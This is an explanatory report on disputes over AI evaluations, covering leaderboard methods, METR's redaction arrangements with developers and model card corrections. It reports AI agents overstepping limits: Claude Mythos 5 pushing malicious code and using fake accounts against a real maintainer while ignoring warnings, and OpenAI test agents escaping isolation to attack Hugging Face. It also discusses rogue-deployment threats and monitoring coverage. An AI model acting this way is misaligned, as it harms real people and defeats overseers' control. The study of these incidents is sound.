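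Arena has a good point. If the versions really differ that much in quality, most of the winner's higher score reflects that difference. If they are equally good, the spread is luck, which matters less as votes accumulate. But Arena's defence on identical copies partly supports the researchers, because a company that publishes its best score benefits from random variation. With the margins Arena quoted, roughly 20 to 27 points either way, the best of ten identical copies would start out some 15 to 20 points too high. This is far below 100 points but may be enough to move a model up a leaderboard where scores are close.

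It is unclear whether the researchers showed Arena their findings before publishing them. Arena wrote that it was in "active and productive conversation" with them and had given them the confidence intervals that they left out, but it didn't say when they first made contact or whether it had seen a draft. Both sides also had a stake in the findings, since Cohere, which led the research, develops models that compete on the leaderboard, and Arena's standing depends on people trusting its scores.

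Arena didn't dispute the count of Meta's private versions, and it accepted several recommendations. It promised to mark retired models, after the study found that 205 of 243 models had gone inactive without explanation. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the new model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes. That rule would apply to Meta's 27 versions if Meta tested them in parallel, but not to Google's 10.

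Arena said that it was working with the researchers to amend the paper. *The Leaderboard Illusion* still includes the gain of about 100 points, presented as the result of a simulation, and the charge of an undisclosed policy. Arena's reply is on its own website, so a reader of the paper could easily miss it.

### Mythos 5: two accounts of one incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported on an incident that its own test had helped to cause. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model instead targeted a real software project on the internet, submitting malicious code and setting up fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, described sustained action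 against real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported a total of 19 such actions by the models in the test.

Anthropic first responded by telling Axios that the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate such agents safely. This was a mild reminder that testers have responsibilities too, but AISI had already disclosed that it had given the models internet access and turned off their cyber safeguards. The Record reported that AISI had also asked people to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance".

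In August AISI could not tell when the model had understood that its targets were real. Blame depended mostly on this, because a model that ignores evidence that it is not in a simulation has a worse problem than one that sincerely but mistakenly believes it is in one. To investigate, the two organisations agreed to let a few researchers on each side study the full transcripts and a larger group see redacted ones.

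*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI edited the summary of earlier work that the model had relied on just before the attack. AISI added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then let the model continue in a simulated environment. With all 16 additions, the model attacked in every run. When AISI also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. When asked directly, it often said that an attack would harm a real person. AISI concluded that Mythos 5 had probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it adopted whatever conclusion let it continue the task.

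Anthropic published its own assessment, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day, 23 October. It confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of AISI's 43 runs, and calls some of the behaviour that AISI reported "concerning". It also notes that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, which was then standard in its cyber tests but no longer is.

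XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the accounts differ on why newer models behaved better. The possible explanations are better training and a greater awareness of being tested. AISI ran 100 further simulated scenarios, and Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of its runs. The later Opus 5 did so in 1%, and Opus 5.5 never did. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected that their alignment was being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not confidently attribute the improvement to alignment. They also say that they lack information that Anthropic has about how the models were trained.

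AISI's caution seems right on this evidence. The drop from 60% to zero may be the success a developer would like it to be, but the newer models would produce the same figures if they had learned to recognise the test. An experiment in which the models couldn't tell they were being tested would help separate the two explanations. METR, which had looked into an incident at OpenAI with the research group Redwood, has agreed to review the transcripts independently, so a third account may follow.

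The October work added to the August report without replacing it. AISI (2026) summarises the investigation in a blog post that links to both the August report and Anthropic's assessment. The institute's web page for the paper by Järviniemi and colleagues has an abstract and links to the paper and the blog post, so readers who start there have to click once more to learn that Anthropic wrote its own account.

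Sharing transcripts also exposed a factual error in Anthropic's account of some separate incidents. On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, the company had disclosed three cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives the new count and explains the omission. It also reports a wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious.

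### Cathedral: how bad was the break-in?

In October 2026 Cathedral, a cybersecurity startup, reported that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) relays the Washington Post's account of Cathedral's draft report. By that account, the agents got in through flaws in other companies' business software and reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Cathedral called the result a "wake-up call" for every American company.

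Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said it reached only a "limited" set of sales, human resources and IT systems. The researchers had not reached users' conversations, source code or model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, by not disclosing everything it had done. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), adds that Anthropic thought Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to an absolute minimum, as good research practice requires.

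Even the 12-hour figure depends on when the count starts. Anthropic said the researchers had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Both statements can be true, but they give very different impressions of how hard the job was. Similarly, the same salary file can fairly be described as both "limited" and "sensitive".

Records could settle only the complaint about disclosure. Cathedral's activity logs and Anthropic's monitoring data should show whether the startup reported everything it did. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral came forward, and that it cut off access the same day. Neither company's logs are public, so readers have only the two companies' statements.

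The Post had Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, read the report and give an outside opinion. According to 凤凰网, Stamos thought that the researchers had found a significant problem, that connected third-party software is a difficulty for everyone, and that Anthropic could have managed it better. His judgment is more useful than either party's, since Cathedral sells security tools and Anthropic's business depends on trust in its systems. One of Cathedral's founders was also reportedly involved in the Pentagon's falling-out with Anthropic.

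Anthropic closed the access routes, but there is no shared record to correct. Readers find press reports based largely on a draft, with Anthropic's objections a few paragraphs down. A formal record with a reply from Anthropic would give them roughly the same thing.

### Which objections a correction could settle

Most of these disputes contained more than one objection, and a record keeper would have needed to deal with them separately.

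| Objection or problem | Type | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| ProPublica's data kept too many reoffenders | Factual error | Corrected data and figures |
| Anthropic counted three incidents instead of four | Factual error | A corrected count |
| The 112% gain was not on the live leaderboard | Factual, if the wording implied otherwise | A corrected sentence |
| Stanford tested the wrong Thomson Reuters tool | Missing evidence | A test of the other tool |
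| Amazon had released a newer version | Missing evidence | A dated note and a retest |
| Newer Claude models may only have recognised the test | Missing evidence | An experiment that hides the test better |
| ProPublica used the wrong fairness measure | Choice of measure | Both measures, side by side |
| Cathedral exaggerated the danger | Framing | A reply |

Corrections work for factual errors because both sides would accept the same proof. But the corrected error may not be the one the subject complained about, and fixing it may not change the main conclusion.

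The subject of a finding often controls the missing evidence. Thomson Reuters could grant or refuse access to its tool, and Anthropic knows how it trained its models. If a company objects to a test, the evaluator can fairly ask it to make a better one possible. The company takes a risk by agreeing, as Thomson Reuters discovered, but readers can also draw conclusions from a refusal.

A "disputed" label suits a dispute that new evidence could settle. It would do little for COMPAS, where the label would have stayed up for ten years without showing readers what the dispute was about. Readers would learn more from seeing the two measures and a sentence on why they conflict.

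### The disputes nobody hears about

These cases can't be used to estimate how often subjects are right when they object, because reporters and academics wrote about them for their well-known companies, striking findings or heated arguments. No public dispute occurs when a developer gets a mislabelled chart in a draft corrected by email, or when an evaluator drops a weak finding before publication. Such private corrections probably concern plain facts more often than public disputes do, since factual errors are the easiest to concede, so the famous cases may well overstate the share of disagreements that are about measures and framing.

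The sample also leaves out people who gave up. Northpointe, Amazon and Thomson Reuters could pay staff to write a rebuttal and expect journalists to read it. A lawyer named in an incident database, or a three-person startup, might have a better case than any of them and never make it in public. To estimate how often objections succeed, researchers would need a record keeper's full log of complaints, including those it rejected or settled privately.

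## What developers may see, correct and redact before a report is published

A developer has the best chance of changing an evaluation report while it is still a draft, because the evaluator has not yet made a public claim to defend and can correct a wrong number without issuing a notice. Without a notice, outsiders find it hard to tell whether the developer pointed out a mistake or persuaded the evaluator to drop a true but unwelcome finding. They can at least read the terms of the review if the evaluator publishes them, as some now do.

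Those terms can give a developer two powers. A *redaction right* lets it remove defined kinds of information, such as trade secrets, before publication. *Editorial control* lets it decide what the report says. A developer can have a redaction right without editorial control, but the distinction is less clear when almost all the evidence is secret, because the evaluator can't publicly support its argument with facts it had to omit.

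### From draft to publication

Suppose an evaluator spends two weeks inside an AI company and finds that the company's monitoring software checks 12% of the sessions in which AI agents work on internal code. The evaluator's draft report calls this coverage "poor". The company's review of the draft might then go as follows.

1. The evaluator sends the company the draft, or only the passages that use confidential information, and sets a date for comments.
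2. The company lists factual errors. It points out that coverage rose to 21% in the second week and sends the logs.
3. The company requests redactions. It wants both percentages out, because an attacker could use them to estimate the chance of getting caught.
4. The evaluator decides. It checks the logs and adds the new figure. If the company has a redaction right, the percentages may have to go, but the two sides might agree on "less than a quarter". The company would also prefer "partial" to "poor", and here the evaluator can simply refuse.
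5. The evaluator publishes. Readers may see the company's objection to "poor" and a note about the missing figures, or they may see neither.

The company will probably put all three complaints in one email, and the evaluator has to separate them. The evaluator can settle the first by checking the logs. The second depends on a security risk that the company may understand better than the evaluator. The third is a difference of opinion, and if the evaluator gives in just to avoid conflict, readers lose a judgment they might have wanted.

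Without the date in step 1, a company can delay a report by repeatedly asking for another week. Security researchers often deal with this by announcing in advance that they will publish after a fixed period, commonly 90 days.

### From approval to notice

METR has published the terms of several of its reviews, and they have changed considerably in little more than a year. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. Sato, a METR staff member, later told a reader in an online comment that METR had removed details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato wrote that none of this affected the conclusions. The answer was helpful, but readers of the post had to come across the comment to see it.

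The companies had less power over METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

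METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved the non-public information that METR could release about it. METR next wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve, and sent them a draft one week before publication, explicitly as notice. During that week, METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information that the companies supplied.

The companies controlled the release of their evidence but not METR's conclusions, and the main conclusion was unfavorable. METR thought the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though they couldn't have made those deployments very hard to shut down.

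The companies still had one large power, which was to leave the exercise silently, for any reason, until they approved the release of their information. A company that disliked its private report could have withdrawn without the public ever learning that it took part. The four named companies stayed, but readers can't know whether any others withdrew.

METR says, with unusual frankness, that its need for good working relationships with companies affected how readily it fought redactions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and in some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment.

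Each of those omissions sounds reasonable on its own, since careful writers cut weak claims that the argument doesn't need. But if editors apply an easier test to weak claims that flatter a company than to weak claims that embarrass it, the report will be biased towards the company even though each cut is defensible.

### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI had broader rights over METR's next big report. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a hacking test found a way to exchange messages, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

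OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. Nearly everything the investigators read was non-public, including about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, so OpenAI could redact most of their evidence.

The best-documented cut was to quotations. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing its intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the rest in curly brackets, adding angle brackets where they weren't sure what the agent had meant. OpenAI also had them remove some figures and part of one agent's name.

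Paraphrasing a redacted passage is much better than leaving a gap, but readers have to trust the investigators more than they would with a direct quotation. Judging whether an agent knew it was doing something forbidden can depend on a few words of its reasoning, and readers who see only the investigators' wording can't check that interpretation against the original.

OpenAI's feedback went beyond redactions, and in response the investigators made "corrections and edits to structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". Edits to emphasis and tone are harder to judge from outside than corrections, because they could make a report fairer or merely gentler. METR acknowledges that its judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction were influenced by a concern that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident, but it stands by its substantive claims.

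The contact with OpenAI also made the report more accurate. The original plan was for two days on the premises. In their first private report, the investigators raised questions about how OpenAI had put together the datasets, and OpenAI invited them back. In their second, they noted that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back again and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. They learned only on that third visit that "PHASEONE", a term used throughout the agents' messages, was the name of an agent. They had taken it for a phase of one of the agents' projects, a mistake that an outsider working from a leaked copy of the messages could easily have published.

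The process was also quick. The investigators first arrived on 29 July, finished their last visit on 16 August and published ten days later.

Critics objected that OpenAI's power to strike out text gave it editorial control, and that the result should not be called independent. This goes a little too far. OpenAI could remove facts, but by METR's account it had no right to insert claims or rewrite conclusions, and the published findings were bad for OpenAI. It did have a say in some of the wording, because it and METR had to find "mutually agreeable language" to describe each redaction. Critics also said that OpenAI could punish an unwelcome report by refusing access next time, which is hard to deny and which METR more or less concedes.

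The critics' complaint about scope seems stronger. OpenAI set the dates to cover, and the investigators had seven specific questions to answer. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators also couldn't query the internal model most involved in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated that model and closed it to its own researchers as well. The extra visits show that OpenAI was willing to provide more data, but the questions stayed narrow. A fair review of the draft can't make up for these limits, because it can't add findings that the investigators had no chance to make.

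OpenAI reviewed the investigators' report before publication, but the investigators didn't get to review OpenAI's own report on the incident, which drew partly on their work. Other parties also had an interest in the investigators' draft. The investigators describe some tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking test, as impossible and therefore effectively broken, and the people who built the test might have liked to check that claim. However, a right to review usually comes from a confidentiality agreement, so it tends to go to parties that provide confidential information in return.

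### What a redaction statement tells the reader

The Hugging Face report has a *redaction summary statement* near the top, which says that OpenAI redacted no information important to the conclusions except where the report explicitly notes it. The Frontier Risk Report has almost the same sentence about its four companies.

The wording makes sense once the possible redactions are separated.

| What the company struck out | What the reader sees |
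|---|---|
| Something the evaluator thinks unimportant | Possibly nothing |
| Something important that both sides agree how to describe | A note in the text |
| Something important that they can't agree how to describe | A qualified statement at the top |

In the last row, the company redacts a crucial fact and refuses any description of it, but the evaluator can still warn readers that something important is missing. This gives the company an incentive to accept a reasonable description, because a vague warning at the top of the report may look worse than the fact itself.

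The word "important" is a weak point because the evaluator decides what it covers. METR calls this a subjective judgment. It says that the companies in the Frontier Risk Report had it remove several interesting details that supported its key claims, and that the text doesn't note these removals. In the invented example, the evaluator might remove the 12% figure, keep the word "poor" and honestly report that its conclusion didn't depend on the exact number. But a reader who thinks 12% is quite good for a new monitoring system would have wanted to see the figure.

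A statement like this also covers only what the company removed, not what the evaluator left out because it expected an argument. METR separately disclosed some omissions of that kind, though few companies or evaluators would have complained if it hadn't.

### When the best evidence stays secret

Anthropic has had both the broadest formal power over a METR report and a narrower one, and it used the narrower one far more.

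Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026. Anthropic redacted nothing. The reviewers changed no conclusions during the process and made only minor edits after Anthropic's feedback.

This is reassuring about Anthropic's conduct in October, but it is weak evidence about vetoes, because if a company vetoed a report, the public would most likely never see it.

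On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team the employee-like access it had promised in September, and that METR would publish the results. Anthropic said it can't make all its safety information public because some would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that material and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

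METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed three weeks later and examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

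| METR report | Developer's power before publication | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, August 2025 | OpenAI had to approve the post | Checklist details, some reasoning extracts, context on an interim report |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Four companies approved the release of their non-public information and could leave silently; no approval of the report | Some supporting details |
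| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | OpenAI could redact non-public information, except the general scope and terms | Raw reasoning beyond thirty passages, some figures |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part | Nothing |
| R&D acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

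The difference between the last two rows makes sense given what METR had seen in each case. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal Risk Report and call their review relatively lightweight, while the November team had extensive private data. An evaluator who sees more secrets will have more to leave out, and a report may have no redactions simply because the evaluator saw nothing sensitive. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how defensive a company is.

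METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. Despite those gaps, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, included a conclusion unwelcome to Anthropic. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thought that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. If Anthropic had been determined to suppress criticism, it would presumably have fought hard over that statement.

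Readers can't check METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence. This matters because, as METR explains, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were unsure how to read it. Taking METR's word would be easy enough if the evidence had pointed clearly one way, but since it didn't, other experts' readings would have been useful.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, had made this case in a personal capacity a few weeks earlier. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outside scientists have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but shouldn't have to trust their judgment on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, outsiders can also tell a tough evaluator from an overly friendly one. Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff time rule out perfect transparency.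 The Hugging Face report, for example, came without the investigators' prompts or code, but Cotra thought a careful reader could interpret it about as well as an investigator, which nobody could claim for the November assessment.

Cotra also wants competitors to read these reports, because public documents are the main way AI companies learn about one another's safety practices. Anthropic redacted its evidence partly to keep competitors from learning from it. These aims are partly compatible, because a company could help its rivals become safer by describing how it monitors its agents, without helping them speed up by revealing how it doubled the pace of its research. The November assessment was about the pace of research, where the case for secrecy is probably strongest, so it may not be typical of future assessments.

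Reviewers can disclose changes to a draft even when the evidence must stay secret. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and published two versions of its review, the original and one updated to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. Both have an appendix that describes the review process and how the versions differ. Readers can see what METR thought at first and what the exchange with Anthropic changed. Reviewers could disclose edits to "emphasis" and "tone" in the same way.

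### Contesting a score

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives developers a more formal chance to object, and confidentiality is rarely at issue. Researchers at Stanford and other universities grade AI developers on how much they disclose about matters such as training data, labour and the effects of their models. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten developers on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Two researchers scored each developer from public information. Before publication, the team sent the developers their scores and invited them to contest any they thought were wrong.

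Most of the developers contested some scores, but the resulting changes affected the overall results only slightly. The format made these disputes manageable because a developer who objected to a zero had to point to a public document that disclosed the information, and the researchers could read it. The researchers made the final decision, and no developer could stop publication.

For the 2024 edition, the team instead asked developers to submit reports on their own practices, and 14 did. Developers could now gain a point by disclosing new information, as well as by showing that the researchers had missed an existing disclosure. This is a good use of a review because the public learns more. But a developer that expected a poor score could decline to take part, which is a milder form of the silent exit in the Frontier Risk Report.

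For the 2025 edition, which covered 13 companies, the researchers compiled the information themselves when a company didn't submit a report. The average score fell from 58 to 40. Some of that fall may reflect a real decline in transparency, but the researchers had also revised the indicators and changed the mix of companies, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. Scoring companies that refused to submit a report probably lowered the average by itself, because such companies are unlikely to be very transparent.

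An indicator in the index is easier to contest than most evaluation findings. Both sides can look up whether a company discloses the size of its training data, but they can't look up whether its monitoring is poor. Judging by the index, evaluators could speed up part of a review by breaking a report into separate claims and asking the developer to attach evidence to each objection. Arena's dispute with *The Leaderboard Illusion* included at least one point, the name of a benchmark, that such a list could have settled in a day.

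### Three proposals for who has the last word

Recent proposals would all let a developer respond to a finding, but they differ on what should happen if the response doesn't persuade the evaluator.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues want objections and answers published together as a matter of procedural fairness. In the monitoring example, the company would explain why "poor" is unfair, and the auditor why it kept the word. The auditor still decides, but has to give its reasons to the same readers. This should discourage careless findings and objections. It works less well for outsiders, who would get only a summary of the audit, unless the summary includes the exchange.

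*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* focuses on the developer's opportunities for delay and concealment. It would give the company a limited time to check facts, allow redactions only on narrow grounds, and have disagreements published. The company in the example could correct the 12% figure within that time. It could have the percentages redacted if they would help an attacker, but not because 12% looks bad. This redaction right is narrower than the ones OpenAI had in August and Anthropic had in November, which allowed them to remove anything non-public.

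Even if a company may redact details only for security or commercial sensitivity, someone has to decide which redactions qualify. Almost any detail of a company's security could help an attacker slightly, and a lawyer can describe almost any embarrassing number as commercially sensitive, so these narrow grounds won't restrain the company much if it makes the decision itself. If the evaluator decides, the company may share less in the first place.

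In a November 2026 paper on independent verification organisations (private bodies that would check AI developers against agreed standards), Kalkar and colleagues propose a separate expert panel for contested findings. This would take some of these decisions away from both sides and give them to people with no stake in the draft or the product. The panel would be most useful for disputes over test methods, where a few specialists could say whether switching off a safety filter made a test unfair. It would help less with a dispute over a word such as "poor", which the experts might just settle by their own taste.

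The panel would also need to see the redacted evidence, so the company would have to trust several more people with its secrets. Good candidates may be scarce, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies, used to work for them or hope to get access as evaluators. A ruling could also take months. If the company will replace the model in two months, publishing the disagreement promptly may be more useful than waiting for the panel to rule.

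The proposals are fairly easy to combine. An evaluator could give the company ten days to check facts, then publish the report on the eleventh with any disagreement included. It would send only disputes about method to a panel, whose ruling would appear later as a dated addition, so the panel would never delay publication.

### What legislation changes

All the METR reviews depended on the companies' consent. From 2028, SB 315, the Illinois audit law, will weaken one of the companies' strongest forms of leverage, the threat to refuse a review, because a developer that must have an audit would break the law by quietly dropping out. It may still prefer a lenient auditor to a strict one. A duty to undergo an audit also doesn't by itself settle who decides a disputed finding, so much will depend on the contract between developer and auditor unless the law or later rules fix its terms.

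California's SB 813 would have given developers more to lose in such a dispute. Under the version that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by their models. Losing a certificate would have meant losing that defence, which is a much stronger reason for a formal appeal, with a written decision by someone new, than harsh wording in a blog post. Developers would also have had far more reason to contest every adverse finding, and certifying bodies would have had to budget for that.

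### Is the review worth its price?

The Hugging Face investigation shows both the benefits and the drawbacks of working with a developer. Without OpenAI's cooperation, the investigators would have had no transcripts, and without repeated contact they would have misunderstood a central figure. But readers got fewer of the agents' own words, and METR edited the text partly to keep other companies willing to give access in future. For an incident on that scale, this was probably a good trade, because an entirely independent report based on press releases would have been much less useful.

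OpenAI might have taken part with fewer powers than it had. A company needs to see a draft to catch mistakes, and it needs some right to protect real secrets, but neither requires a veto or unlimited time to comment. Four of the largest developers took part in the Frontier Risk Report without any right to approve the final text. They may have accepted this only because they could withdraw silently, so we can't assume that all four would have joined without that option.

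Little is known about how much developers' reviews soften reports. METR has admitted to some softening, but an evaluator can't easily judge how much it has softened its own work, and one that accepted every change a developer requested would have little reason to say so. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company they assess and don't depend on it financially. METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted an estimated $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for the investigation. With either safeguard, evaluators still depend on developers for access.

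A cheap experiment could show how developers' reviews change reports. Before sending a draft to the developer, the evaluator could deposit a sealed copy with a university or another evaluator. After a year or two, when most of the confidential details were no longer sensitive, someone with no stake in either organisation could compare the drafts with the published reports and count how many changes corrected a fact, protected confidential information or only softened the wording. Evaluators who expected this comparison might also find it easier to refuse changes that only soften the wording.

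## Challenging a model card that the developer wrote

When METR reviews Anthropic, Anthropic can comment on the draft, but Anthropic's customers can't comment on drafts of its system cards. Suppose a clinic buys a model whose card reports a score of 91% on a test of medical questions. The clinic tries 100 questions from the same test, and the model scores 78%. The developer knows which prompts, settings and model version produced the 91%, but the clinic doesn't. The developer also decides whether to change the card, whereas a company disputing an entry in an incident database has to persuade the database's editor, even if it knows more than the editor does.

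The clinic may also be wrong. If it cut off the model's reasoning to save money, both figures could be accurate, and the most useful change to the card would be a line about settings.

### How a card changes

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 without a changelog. By 6 March, it had listed four dated sets of changes. Some changes were trivial, such as the capitalisation of footnotes. Others corrected scores, with reasons given. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, a better method of detecting cheating flagged three more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. Anthropic marked them wrong without rerunning the test, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%.

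All four corrected scores fell, each by less than a quarter of a percentage point. A one-word edit on 10 February could matter more. The card had described an earlier promise to write sabotage risk reports for "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5, and the edit changed this to "all future frontier models". The changelog gives both wordings and explains that the second matches the original promise in the Opus 4.5 card. Readers can check this, which would be much harder if Anthropic had replaced the file without recording the change.

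None of the entries mentions a complaint from outside. They show that Anthropic corrects mistakes it finds itself, but they are little help in predicting how it would respond to the clinic's email. Anthropic also put successive versions at different web addresses, so a link saved on launch day may not lead to the March corrections.

Other developers have used different methods. OpenAI has published addenda, separate documents that extend an earlier card, including one for GPT-5-Codex in September 2025. An addendum works better for covering a new product than for correcting a mistake, because anyone who opens only the original card will still read the mistake. Google DeepMind put a "last updated" date on its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Returning readers can tell from a date alone that a card has changed, but they need an old copy to see what changed.

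Anthropic has also corrected a conclusion in a later document. In February 2026 it rated one risk from its models as very low, and in August it changed its February rating to low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic's explanation that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Hardly anyone outside Anthropic could have raised this objection in February, because it required knowing how Anthropic had configured its contractors' tools.

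Outsiders have a more formal way to challenge a model card on Hugging Face, where the card for a downloadable model is a text file with a public edit history. Any registered user can start a discussion on the model's page or propose an edit, known as a pull request. The model's owner decides whether to accept the edit, and can also close the discussion or turn the feature off. If the owner ignores a good correction, it stays in a separate tab that many readers of the card will never open. Still, the clinic could post its 78% figure there publicly, with a date, which it can't do on a PDF.

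### METR and the survey of 16 people

The best-documented outside challenge is to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which covers the whole company rather than one model. One section is about automated research and development (R&D), where AI does most of the work of advancing a technical field and could speed up progress in dangerous fields. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from this as very low because it believed Opus 4.6 couldn't replace even an entry-level researcher.

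Anthropic's tests no longer gave much support to that belief. On one internal set of research tasks, the model scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 limit Anthropic had set for ruling out entry-level ability. So Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, asking them whether, within three months and with some improvements to its tools, the model could probably become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

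METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In the report's staff survey, the lowest-probability answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at zero. Staff could see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and a heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic also sent follow-up messages to the five people who at first gave a more worrying answer. This could only make the result less worrying, though METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard.

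METR also objected to the argument itself, saying that AI could run all the experiments while people chose only the general direction, and that research might speed up dangerously even without full automation.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. By then Opus 4.6 had been on sale for months without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field, and METR had its own test results. The finding is awkward to correct because the conclusion was probably right but the evidence for it was weak. Adding a note beside the "very low" rating that points to METR's objections would be more accurate than changing the rating.

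One sentence needed correcting because its phrase "none of the participants" counted a missing answer as a no. Five participants had initially answered differently, and one of them never directly gave an answer below the threshold, even after the follow-up. METR suggested reporting that one person had not directly answered and the other 15 had put the chance below 50%. A careful outsider could have learned about the five initial answers from the Opus 4.6 system card, but the missing answer came to light only because Anthropic told METR about it privately.

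METR started its official review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and published the original and updated versions on 8 May. The updated version anticipates Anthropic's revisions and drops two complaints. One was about the missing answer, and the other was that the report had left out the word "modest", which the survey had used to describe the improvements in tools. The updated version keeps the criticisms of the survey's design and the verdict that the evidence was inadequate.

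It is unclear whether Anthropic made the two edits. In May, METR promised a further review if the public report changed in ways that affected its opinions. *Updates*, METR's list of publications, showed no such review as of late November, which is consistent with Anthropic either revising the report exactly as METR expected or not revising it at all. If Anthropic didn't revise it, METR's updated review describes the report as clearer than it is. METR reduced the risk of misleading readers by advising them to use the original version.

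Two months earlier, METR had a stronger basis for its second review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, because it worked from a revised document that Anthropic had already sent (METR, 2026). An evaluator that wants to acknowledge a correction should probably wait until it has the new text.

### The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, had none of the access METR had when it accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what precautions each level of ability requires. In its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity for the first time, "activating the associated safeguards", although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

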